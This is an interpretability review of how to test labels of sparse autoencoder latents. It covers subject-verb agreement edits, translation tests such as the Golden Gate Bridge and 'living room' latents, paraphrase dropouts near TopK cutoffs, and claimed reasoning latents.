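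Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by changing each noun separately. They combined ten sentence templates, 40 subjects and 20 distractors (nouns that should not affect the verb), with both nouns in singular and plural form, which gives 10 × 40 × 20 × 4 = 32,000 prompts. They kept examples that had the same number of tokens and corresponding words in the same positions. From each starting prompt they made two edits:

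| Prompt | What changed | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| The key near the cabinet | nothing | is |
| The keys near the cabinet | the subject | are |
| The key near the cabinets | the distractor | is |

(These sentences are illustrations.) They then copied the activations of a few latents from an edited prompt into the original. This counted as a success only if copying from the prompt with the changed subject switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" and copying from the prompt with the changed distractor did not. They used separate templates and words for choosing the latents and for testing them.

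The purpose of the experiment was to compare ways of finding important latents. Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's predictions suffer when they set each one to zero. Delisle and Tan found that in many models, the top of this ranking is full of latents that help to rebuild a few enormous values in the model's activity. Those values are mostly the same whatever the text says. Excluding these latents from the ranking gave better candidates for editing agreement. The table shows the percentage of successes with five latents, averaged over three SAEs:

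| Model | Usual ranking | Ranking after exclusion | Verb unchanged by the distractor edit, after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 0 | 99.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 31.9 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 4.2 | 98.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 64.8 | 100 |

A high score in the last column is weak evidence on its own, because an edit that does nothing also leaves the verb unchanged. Pythia-160M, for example, passes the control almost every time but never passes the test. The control is informative for Gemma, where the same latents changed the verb in about 65% of cases when the subject changed and never when the distractor did. Gemma needed only one latent to reach 64.5%. Most failures came from subject edits that were too weak to switch the verb. Doubling the copied change raised the success rate after exclusion from 9% to 49% in GPT-2 and from 65% to 79% in Gemma.

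Copying activations from a control sentence would also have revealed the problem with 4:mlp:961. Changing "man" to "men" barely affects the latent's ordinary activation, so copying it should do little to the verb. Changing "dog" to "dogs" does affect it, and copying the changed activation could push the model towards a plural verb when the subject is still singular. The latent would then fail both parts of the test, even though it looks like a reliable latent for plural verbs when set to a high value by hand.

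Delisle and Tan's test measures only "is" and "are", a gap that Solinsky and Pakhomov's verb score would fill. The test also checks only one kind of irrelevant change. Replacing "keys" with "teachers" keeps the subject plural but changes what it refers to, so a latent for plural subjects should stay on, while one for plural inanimate objects should switch off.

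## Translating the input: the Golden Gate Bridge and "living room" latents

Translating a text changes almost every word but keeps the subject, so it can distinguish a latent for a thing from a latent for a word. A latent for bridges should fire on the French *pont* and the German *Brücke*, while a latent for the word "bridge" should not.

If a latent stays active after translation, the original English words can't be the whole explanation. A latent that stops activating is harder to interpret. The missing words may be the cause, but translation also changes the grammar, word order and number of tokens, and the model may handle the new language poorly. Some labels, such as SAGE's "can't" label, also imply that the latent should stop activating.

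### The bridge in other languages

Templeton and colleagues had no good way to measure how reliably a latent fires on text that fits its label, because it is hard to generate such text without bias. As a basic check, they tested their Golden Gate Bridge latent, 34M/31164353, on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In every example, the latent fired strongly and had the highest average activation of any latent. This is a demanding standard, since a latent for Russian text could fire on every word of the Russian example.

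The researchers first removed any English in parentheses, because articles in other languages often give a subject's English name there after the local one. A latent for the words "Golden Gate Bridge" would have fired on that name, and the name could also have affected the activations on every word after it.

Some traces of English remained. The Greek article transliterates "Golden Gate" as γκόλντεν γκέιτ. The Russian and Vietnamese articles are better tests because they translate the name, but both keep "San Francisco", which the Russian one writes in Cyrillic. All three also mention a suspension bridge, the water it crosses and San Francisco, so a latent for "San Francisco landmarks" might have passed this test too. And the bridge is so famous that Claude's training data probably included text about it in all these languages, which would not be true of most bridges.

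Two more inputs would help. One is the first sentence of the article on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, in the same languages, which would keep the city and the style but change the bridge. The other is a Russian sentence about the medieval gate in Vladimir that is also called *Золотые ворота* ("Golden Gate"). This is a cue-only input, with the same name in another context, so a latent for the bridge should stay off, or at least be much weaker.

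Templeton and colleagues also found that the latent fires on pictures of the bridge, even though they had trained the SAE only on text. This counts against another rival label, that the latent responds only to the bridge's names in different languages.

### "Living room" in English and French

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent that failed a translation test. They were checking whether classifiers built on SAE latents do better than simpler ones on 113 tasks, one of which was to decide whether an English text contained the phrase "living room". Latent 122774 in Gemma-2-9B, which a language model had labelled as mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on this task. This means that a random text with the phrase scored higher than a random text without it 99% of the time. After the researchers translated the texts into French,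 the AUC fell to 0.64 (guessing would give 0.5).

The full classifier, which used eight latents, also did badly in French. Irrelevant latents, such as one labelled as objects and materials related to scientific experiments, weren't the main cause, since keeping only the latent with the most relevant label raised the AUC on the French texts by just 0.024. Kantamneni and colleagues then had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages. Latent 122774 was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it didn't fire on the French one at all.

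The label "mentions of living rooms" is too broad because it implies that the latent will fire in French. "The English phrase *living room*" fits much better. Each of the two French tests also makes up for a weakness in the other. The classifier uses only the last token of a text, so translation could have lowered its score just by moving the phrase further from the end. That can't explain why the latent didn't fire on the French phrase by itself. The phrase by itself may be ambiguous, because the usual French word, *salon*, can also mean a trade fair or a hairdresser's, but a full sentence usually makes the meaning clear.

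The latent must have been on at the end of some French texts, which the narrower label doesn't explain. If it had been off at the end of all of them, every comparison would have been a tie and the AUC would have been exactly 0.5 instead of 0.64.

### How to read the result

| Where the latent is on | Label this favours | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| in every language tested | the subject | whether it stays off for unrelated sentences in each language and for the same name in another context |
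| in one language | that language's words, or the subject when described in that language | whether the translation has the same meaning and the model understands it |
| only in languages the model knows well | the subject, but over a limited range | whether the model understands the other languages and the SAE represents them well |

The test needs unrelated sentences because texts in different languages can share more than their subject. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes latents that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model answered a problem. Several of them fired on the full stop or colon before the answer, which was always a number. Labelling these latents with the problem's subject would have been wrong, even though they fired across languages.

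A tester can check that a model understands a translation by asking it to translate the text back or answer a question about it. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used a check like this on Hindi, Chinese and other languages rewritten in Latin letters. It compared the latents that fire mainly in one language when the text is in its original script with those for the Latin version. The overlap, which is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either, was usually below 0.3. (Two sets of 15 latents that share 8 have an overlap of 8/22, or 0.36.) The larger models could still translate the rewritten text fairly well, so a failure to understand it doesn't seem to explain the low overlap.

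### Latents that many languages share

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared grammatical latents in 23 languages. They used Llama-3-8B, trained on text that was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, built to support all 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, such as number or gender, they trained a classifier on the model's activations and found the 32 latents that most influenced its output. Up to half of these latents were the same across languages, and the two models gave similar results. Latent 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

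The researchers then removed latents to see how much the classifiers depended on them. Removing every latent that at least two languages shared lowered average accuracy for Llama to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those latents lowered it to 64%, so the classifiers depended mostly on that smaller group.

A latent that many languages share can still be mislabeled. Different grammatical values, such as past tense and plural number, shared 13.9% of their multilingual latents on average, but masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%. Many languages mark both in the same word, so a latent that looks like "masculine" in 15 languages might be "masculine singular". Varying gender and number separately would distinguish the two. The sentences weren't translations of each other, so the study shows that languages share some latents for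 grammar, but not that any one latent stays active when a sentence is translated.

The SAE can cause a latent not to activate in some languages. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAE mostly on English text and measured how well Llama predicted text when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. On a scale where 1 means no loss in prediction quality, the score was 0.93 for English and French but 0.81 for Chinese. A latent's failure to activate on Chinese text may therefore reflect a poor reconstruction.

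Jing and colleagues compared their latents for 24 matching phenomena in Chinese and English by measuring the share of English latents that also appeared in the Chinese set. The overlap was higher in the first 16 of Llama's 32 layers than in the last 16. It was also higher for meaning and language use than for word forms and sentence structure, which fits poorly with the extensive sharing of grammar in the 23-language study. Grammar may overlap less here because Chinese has no verb endings for tense and no grammatical gender, so it has fewer close grammatical matches to English. Only two of the 24 phenomena concerned word forms, so that part of the comparison is weak.

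Serbian allows a cleaner test, because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other without changing a word. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and compared the latents active at the last token in Gemma-3-27B. These are the average overlaps across all layers:

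| Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| the same Serbian sentence in two alphabets | 0.73 |
| Serbian and Russian translations, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation | 0.39 |
| an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

The last row is the control. Without it, 0.39 might look low, but it is three times what unrelated sentences produce.

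These overlaps describe groups of latents, so Karne also tested individual labels. He chose latents that fired on both an English sentence and its reworded Russian translation, and whose labels described a subject instead of a language or a style. These latents failed to fire on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English rewording. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because latents had to fire in English to be chosen but did not have to fire in Serbian.

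The comparison between alphabets avoids this problem because the words and the translation are the same in both. The latents missed sentences in Serbian Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Serbian Latin. Karne suggests that the model saw less Serbian Cyrillic in training. If so, a latent's label may name the right subject but omit the range of text in which the latent detects it.

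A smaller study, *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), supports the idea that the model's ability matters. It tested Gemma models of five sizes on 30 Serbian sentences. The overlap between alphabets rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while the overlap for unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The two alphabets have no tokens in common, so shared spelling can't explain the result.

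Two differences may explain why Verma and colleagues, unlike the Serbian studies, found little overlap after changing the script. They counted only latents associated with a particular language, while the Serbian studies counted every active latent, including those for the text's topic. People also write Serbian in both alphabets, whereas Chinese in Latin letters is rare in a model's training data.

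A latent can be active in many languages yet have little effect on the model's output in any of them. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) studied latents associated with starting a translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. In each model, more than 20 latents were often active in every setting used for the search, but nearly all of them had small or inconsistent effects when strengthened or removed. Only one latent per model reliably improved translations when strengthened and worsened them when removed, across 23 language settings.

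### Text that switches language

Some latents respond to the language itself. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found them by running translations of the same 100 sentences in ten languages through three models. For each latent and language, they calculated

ν = mean activation in that language − average of the means in the other nine

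The sentences have the same content in every language, so their content can't explain a high ν. Removing a language's two highest-scoring latents hurt the model's ability to predict text in that language much more than in others.

A latent that scores highly for Spanish could be responding to Spanish words or to the Spanish text around them. To distinguish the two, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write sentences that ended in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. One English sentence about a museum visit ended in *galería* instead of "gallery". They measured the latents' activations at the noun, with and without the words before it.

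French and Korean nouns barely activated the Spanish latents on their own, but activated them more after a Spanish opening, though still less than Spanish nouns did. The Spanish opening also weakened the French latents on French nouns and the Korean latents on Korean nouns. The label "Spanish words" is too narrow, because the surrounding language also affects activation. But adding an opening also changes the noun's position, so a Thai opening of the same length would be a better comparison than no opening.

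The context effect may not depend on grammar. When Verma and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence, the sets of language-associated latents often kept an overlap above 0.7 with the original sets in languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. The sets changed more in several languages that use the Latin alphabet.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that a latent for Chinese can also respond before any Chinese appears. In all five models tested, when the model unexpectedly switched to Chinese, the latent's score rose over the preceding tokens and peaked at the switch. The score was taken before negative values were set to zero, so it can rise while the latent is still off. A tester who recorded only activations might miss the change.

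Switching languages would also help with the "living room" latent, whose failure in French doesn't show whether it needs the English phrase or just an English passage. German works better than French for this test, because English has borrowed the word *salon*. The table shows what three labels predict at the last word or phrase:

| Input | "Living rooms" | "The English phrase *living room*" | "Living rooms in English text" |
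|---|---|---|---|
| The sofa is in the living room | on | on | on |
| The sofa is in the Wohnzimmer | on | off | on |
| Das Sofa steht im living room | on | on | off |
| Das Sofa steht im Wohnzimmer | on | off | off |

An ordinary translation test uses only the first and last rows, which can't separate the two narrower labels. Either of the mixed sentences can.

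## Paraphrase tests, and why a latent can drop out when its label is right

A paraphrase changes a text's words but not its language, so if a latent switches off, the model's weak grasp of a second language can't be the reason. When the invented "apologies" latent switched off for "please forgive my delay", that was evidence against its label. But a latent can also switch off when its response to the text has barely changed, especially in a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents active, so a latent can drop out because others became stronger.

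### Sensitivity and the cutoff

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied this problem in TopK SAEs. They measured each latent's sensitivity, which is the probability that a latent active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it:

S = average, over the texts that activate the latent, of P(latent is active on a paraphrase)

Suppose a latent is active on three texts, and each text has two paraphrases. If the latent stays active on both paraphrases of the first text, one of the second and neither of the third, then S = (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5. In a dropout, the latent is active on the original but not on the paraphrase.

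A TopK encoder gives every latent a score, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Whether a latent is on therefore depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own. The cutoff lies between the kth score and the next one down. In this invented example, k is 3:

| Latent | Score on the original | Activation | Score on the paraphrase | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.20 | 5.20 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
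| B | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| C | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.01 | 0 |
| D | 2.02 | 0 | 2.03 | 2.03 |

The score of C falls by 0.03, or about 1.5%, and the score of D rises by 0.01. That is enough to swap their order, so C's activation goes from 2.04 to zero and D's from zero to 2.03. In an SAE with only a ReLU, both latents would have been on both times, with almost the same activations. Ignoring weak activations doesn't solve the problem, because C's activation of 2.04 wasn't weak.

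A latent's margin is its score minus the highest score that missed the cutoff. On the original text, A has a margin of 5.20 − 2.02 = 3.18 and C has a margin of 0.02, so a much smaller change in scores can make C drop out.

A latent can also drop out while it stays in the top k. When k is large, some of the chosen latents may have zero or negative scores, and the SAE then applies ReLU, which sets their activations to zero.

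### Which latents dropped out

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write two paraphrases of each of 150 web texts, reviewed them by hand, and kept 295 pairs. They used 148 of these pairs to compare SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2.

They compared texts by averaging GPT-2's vectors over all the tokens in each text (up to 64) and running each average through the SAE. This avoids having to match words in the paraphrase to words in the original. But the SAEs were trained to reconstruct the vectors of single tokens, and an average over a passage may not resemble any of those.

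They grouped latents by how often each was active in a separate sample. Rare latents were active 0.5–5% of the time, medium ones 5–50%, and common ones at least half the time. These are the average sensitivities for the smaller and larger SAEs:

| SAE | Rare | Medium | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 latents, k = 32 | 0.650 | 0.683 | 0.998 |
| 12,288 latents, k = 128 | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.956 |

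The researchers conclude that scaling up mainly harms rare latents. Common latents held up better, but medium-frequency latents lost as much as rare ones. The averages also exclude latents active less than 0.5% of the time, which made up 8,758 of the 11,892 working latents in the larger SAE. A latent for one particular bridge would probably be excluded.

The two SAEs differ in width (the number of latents) and k, so Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k. The average sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. It stayed between 0.570 and 0.589 across the three widths, so k caused the decline.

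A larger k moves the cutoff down the ranking, where the scores are closer together. As k increased, the share of texts on which the kth score and the next differed by less than 0.01 rose from 10% to 27% to 54%. Reconstruction also improved, so a researcher who chose k for the best reconstruction would get the least reliable rare latents.

Latents near the cutoff were much more likely to drop out. When the researchers sorted latents into eight groups by margin, the dropout rate was 94.1% in the group nearest the cutoff, 44.7% in the fifth and 0.6% in the farthest. However, the groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs, so they seem to include every latent in the top 128, rare or not, even those with scores of zero or less that were never on.

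Another result suggests a weaker relationship between a latent's margin and whether it drops out. When one latent dropped out and another stayed on, the one that dropped out had the smaller margin 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The eight groups would imply about 90%. The 73% figure may be the better guide for a latent that was really on.

A sensitivity test also needs a comparison with unrelated text. In one such check, rare latents that were active on a text stayed active on 69.0% of its paraphrases, but they were also active on 45.2% of paraphrases of *other* texts. Averaging over whole passages may explain this second rate, which is surprisingly high for latents that are normally active at most 5% of the time. Whatever the cause, much of the apparent sensitivity to meaning in this study would occur without any shared meaning.

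### Training latents to stay on

If close rankings cause dropouts, training that protects latents near the cutoff should reduce them. Huang and colleagues added a penalty that applies when a latent is active on a text but, on the paraphrase, doesn't score clearly above the latents just below the cutoff. On 1,712 new pairs, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 percentage points, and reconstruction hardly changed. (The same SAEs had scored 0.585 before the change on the earlier pairs, so sensitivity also depends heavily on the choice of texts.)

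Much of the gain may come from latents that fire more readily on any text. In the check with unrelated text, the new training raised the share of true paraphrases that kept a latent on by 6.5 points, from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share for unrelated paraphrases by 5.5 points, from 45.2% to 50.7%. On Gemma-2-9B, sensitivity fell by 0.8 points with the new training.

Training the SAE to leave a wider gap at the cutoff lowered rare-latent sensitivity to 0.428 and roughly quadrupled the reconstruction error.

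### Three explanations for a dropout

When a latent drops out, its label may be wrong, it may respond to the wording, or it may have ranked only just above the cutoff before. It can be hard to tell which, as in one of Huang and colleagues' examples. A latent ranked 128th, the last place above the cutoff, with a margin of 0.022 on "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language". It fell to 155th on the paraphrase "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers".

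That looks like a close ranking, but the paraphrase also removed "transcends" and "one of those", and the latent may respond to either. The researchers give no label for the latent, and they warn that many of the latents in such examples had scores of zero or less to begin with.

The ranks alone don't help much. Another latent in the same set fell from 128th to 223rd, but a tiny change in score could cause that 95-place drop if hundreds of scores are packed closely together. A tester should therefore record the latent's score before the cutoff is applied, along with the score it needed to make the cutoff.

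The next table shows how to use these scores with several paraphrases. The four inputs are all apologies, and they cover every combination of including or omitting the words "sorry" and "I". Each entry is a latent's score minus the cutoff, at the token where that difference is highest. The scores are invented. A positive entry means the latent made the cutoff, and in those cases the scores themselves are also above zero.

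| Input | Latent for apologies, near the cutoff | Latent for the word *sorry* | Latent for the word *I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am sorry I am late | +0.1 | +3.0 | +2.5 |
| I apologise for being late | −0.1 | −2.1 | +2.6 |
| Sorry about the delay | −0.1 | +2.8 | −1.9 |
| Please forgive the delay | +0.2 | −2.3 | −2.2 |

The first input could have led a tester to label all three latents "apologies". A tester who tried only the second input would see two of them drop out, and could not tell from the activations that one of those two is labeled correctly.

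The scores and the other paraphrases distinguish the three latents. The first is always within 0.2 of the cutoff, and its dropouts don't correlate with either word. The second falls far below the cutoff whenever "sorry" is missing, so its label should name that word, and under that label the dropouts are correct. The third doesn't respond to apologising, which another input such as "I am early" would confirm.

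If the latent seems to drop out when a paraphrase removes a particular word, the tester can add that word back and change nothing else. For example, a latent for *sorry* should activate on "Please forgive the delay, sorry". Adding one word changes much less than paraphrasing the whole sentence, so there are fewer other explanations for the result.

The number of paraphrases needed depends on how often a correctly labelled latent drops out. If its sensitivity is 0.6, it drops out on 40% of paraphrases, so one dropout is weak evidence against the label. Five dropouts in a row would happen only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵) if the paraphrases were independent, but paraphrases of the same text aren't. If the latent's activation was barely above the cutoff on the original, it may well fall below the cutoff on all five. It is better to paraphrase several different texts on which the latent activates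 well above the cutoff.

Reading the score is also useful for SAEs without a fixed k. Huang and colleagues tested a public JumpReLU SAE, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and doesn't have to outrank the others. Latents closest to their thresholds dropped out in 61.8% of cases, compared with 1.5% for latents farthest above theirs.

### Sensitivity across thousands of latents

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) had already measured sensitivity on a large scale, but with new texts instead of paraphrases. Tian, Tian and Hu gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent and asked for more like them. Sensitivity was the share of the new passages that also activated the latent. They left labels out of the prompt because adding automatic descriptions had made the new passages less likely to activate the latent.

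One study examined 2,061 latents from an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 whose automatic labels predicted activations well, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. A label can therefore describe a latent's examples very well and still be a poor guide to when the latent will fire.

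The new passages might have lacked whatever the latent responds to, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare them with activating passages, without saying which were which. People rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. This is good evidence that the passages looked right to people, though a latent may depend on something people don't notice. Eight latents with good labels had a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, the researchers suspect that the new passages began with the words meant to activate the latent, so the model had no earlier context.

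Tian and colleagues also describe a cause of dropouts called absorption. A general latent, such as one for mathematics, may stay off when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, comes on. A paraphrase that replaces "maths problem" with "algebra problem" could trigger absorption. The label "mathematics" would then need an exception, but it wouldn't be completely wrong. The tester can look for absorption by checking which latents switched on when the first one switched off.

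The two studies reached different conclusions about what makes latents unreliable. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. At a given width, sensitivity was higher when more latents were active at once. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, width made little difference and a larger k reduced sensitivity.

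The range of widths may explain part of the disagreement, since the larger SAEs had 16 times as many latents as the smaller ones in the earlier study but only four times as many in the later one. The studies also tested different latents. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens or often failed to fire when the examples were shortened. This removed 51% of the latents they sampled from the 65,000-latent SAEs and 79% of those from the million-latent ones. The type of SAE is a less likely explanation, because Tian and colleagues saw roughly the same pattern in a smaller comparison that included TopK SAEs. So it is too early to advise testers to prefer SAEs with a small k.

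### One edit changes many latents

Minimal pairs control what changes in the text, but they don't limit what changes inside the model. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this by changing 1,000 prompts in six ways and running them through 27 SAEs for eight language models. One prompt was "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater." They always read the latents at the end of a phrase that was the same in every version. The table shows how many of the latents active there switched off:

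| Change | Example | Active latents that switched off |
|---|---|---|
| replacing a word | "Maya" becomes "Olivia" | 13.3% |
| changing punctuation | a comma after "tickets" | 18.7% |
| adding an instruction | "Restate and answer this same request:" at the start | 45.1% |
| adding an unrelated sentence | "The office window was closed before lunch." at the start | 46.9% |
| adding a format marker | "Prompt:" at the start | 47.8% |
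| adding a distraction | a note about bicycles at the start, which the reader should ignore | 48.7% |

None of these were TopK SAEs, so the latents can't have dropped out by losing a place in a ranking. Many of the dropouts were also systematic. Mei and Ma selected latents that had changed in a consistent direction on some versions of a prompt. On new versions, these latents changed in the same direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for random latents from the same pool of strongly changing ones.

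Keeping the opening the same matters most in a paraphrase test. "I just wanted to say that I am sorry" means nearly the same as "I am sorry", but the added opening can change the latents at "sorry". Adding words after "sorry" is safer, because in most current models later words can't affect the latents there.

Adding even one adjective to a prompt can switch off many of the latents active at a noun. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Between 20% and 60% of the latents active at the original noun typically switched off. They had expected these latents to stay on and some new ones to join them, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. They tested up to five adjectives per noun, and the first usually switched off the most latents.

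A TopK SAE can't avoid such losses when k latents are already active, because each latent the adjective activates has to replace another. But Bolik and colleagues found similar losses in other kinds of SAE. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, since SAEs designed to reduce it had the same problem.

They also looked at the scores before the cutoff. In their main example, a small Gemma 3 model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer had scores near zero at the noun, and few had clearly negative scores. In Mistral-7B, almost all the scores were negative. So the dropouts in the Gemma model often reflect a weak response, while those in Mistral-7B look more like a real reversal. The researchers caution that adding an adjective makes a phrase more specific, so the results may not apply to paraphrases.

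Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that tiny changes to an input, optimised to disturb the latents, could alter which latents were active while the model's output stayed much the same. Similar output therefore doesn't guarantee similar active latents. A tester is unlikely to write such an edit by accident, so this result doesn't show how often ordinary edits mislead.

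A tester can estimate the background rate of dropouts from the same pair of sentences. Suppose 50 latents are active at "shovel" and 20 of them switch off when "yellow" is added. If a latent labelled "garden tools" is one of the 20, its dropout is weak evidence against the label, because 40% of the latents active at that word switched off. If it were the only one of the 50 to switch off, its dropout would deserve much more attention.

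## Latents said to detect reasoning, tested with inserted words and counterexamples

Some recent language models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and several research groups have looked for latents that detect or drive this reasoning. Their proposed labels are hard to test because written reasoning has its own vocabulary. For example, a latent that responds to changes of mind and one that responds to the word "wait" would share many of their top examples.

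### The case for reasoning latents

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model that DeepSeek trained to reason in writing before it answers. They began with a list of words. They compared solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, with reference solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words typical of R1's reasoning, of the same kind as "maybe" and "wait". They then scored each latent:

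ReasonScore = p × H^0.7 − q

p is the latent's share of all latent activation from two tokens before each of the ten words to three after, and q is its share everywhere else. H is 1 if the latent responds equally around all ten words and 0 if it responds around only one, so a latent that responds only around "wait" would score badly. The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring of 65,536 latents and kept 46 that seemed to mark uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

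They also steered the model with these latents. Adding latent 61104 at twice its maximum activation raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%. But the test has only 30 problems, so the gain is four more correct answers. The researchers had also already picked this latent as one of the nine that helped most on another benchmark. Another latent, 16778, made the model's reasoning 14–21% longer, depending on the benchmark.

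The researchers' best evidence against a simple word label comes from Llama-3.1-8B, the model before reasoning training. An SAE trained on that model's activity had no latent similar to any of the 46. After further training on reasoning text, still with the base model, 4% of them appeared, compared with 51–60% when the researchers used both the reasoning text and the reasoning model. The base model processed the same text, with "wait" appearing just as often, so latents for the bare word should have appeared there too. Reasoning training therefore seems to have changed how the model processes these passages. But it may only have changed what the model predicts after "wait", which wouldn't require a latent for reasoning. The researchers also required a close match between directions, so a latent whose direction shifted during training would be wrongly counted as new.

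Other groups report similar effects. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran a Pythia model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Copying a few latents from the first kind of run into the second made the answer more likely. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that steering with latents for particular reasoning strategies raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. The search for those latents began by keeping only ones that make a strategy's keywords more likely, which excluded more than 99% of the SAE's latents. Like ReasonScore, this method would find latents for keywords even if the model had no latent for reasoning.

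### What a reasoning latent would have to do

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, challenged these labels. (Two of them, Ma and Sojoudi, also worked on the 2025 study that searched a corpus for near misses.) They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning latent:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, in many subjects, and much less active on other text.
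- It stays off for ordinary text that merely contains phrases common in written reasoning, such as "therefore".
- It stays on when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary, tone or presentation of some reasoning but keeps the logic.

The second criterion calls for cue-only inputs and the third for meaning-preserving rewrites. The first served to choose the candidates. Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 excerpts of written reasoning with 1,000 excerpts of general text from the Pile, a large public corpus, each at most 64 tokens long. They recorded each latent's highest activation in every excerpt and ranked the latents by Cohen's d, which measures how far apart two groups are relative to the spread within them:

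d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / s

Here s is the standard deviation within the groups, pooled across both. If a latent's activation averages 6 on reasoning and 2 on other text, and s is 5, then d = (6 − 2)/5 = 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the activations followed bell curves with equal spread, a random excerpt from the group with the higher average would have a higher activation than one from the other group 56% of the time at d = 0.2 and 71% of the time at d = 0.8.

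Ma and colleagues took the 100 highest-ranked latents as candidates. They repeated this for 14 main configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. The models were two sizes of Gemma 3 and the DeepSeek model that Galichin and colleagues used. One set of texts contained solutions to hard mathematics problems, and the other covered a wide range of everyday, scientific and philosophical questions.

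The candidate latents depended heavily on the choice of texts. For a given Gemma 3 model and layer, the two lists of 100 candidates shared only 11 to 32 latents. A latent for reasoning in general should rank highly on both lists, so most candidates already looked doubtful under the first criterion.

### Inserting a latent's top words

The next experiment tested the second criterion. For each candidate, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning texts, then inserted a few of them into excerpts from the Pile. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting a three-token phrase. They compared 500 changed excerpts with 500 unchanged ones and classified each latent by the method that produced the largest d.

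| Class | Effect of the inserted words | Required p-value | Candidates per configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8 | below 0.01 | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or no significant effect | 0.05 or above, unless d is below 0.2 | 10–55% |

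(A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the insertion had no effect.)

Ma and colleagues emphasise that 45–90% of the candidates responded, but this range combines the first three classes. A weak response is poor evidence, since a few inserted words might make a passage read slightly more like reasoning. The token-driven class is better evidence. It averages 44% of the candidates and exceeds half in only four of the 14 configurations.

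The result also varies between models. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, only 1–8% of candidates were token-driven, and 44–57% did not respond. So this experiment is strong evidence that many Gemma 3 candidates follow particular words, but much weaker evidence about Gemma 2 candidates.

In one configuration, the researchers also compared the size of the activations. These are the figures across the 100 candidates:

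| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary text with inserted words | 549.8 | 68.5 |
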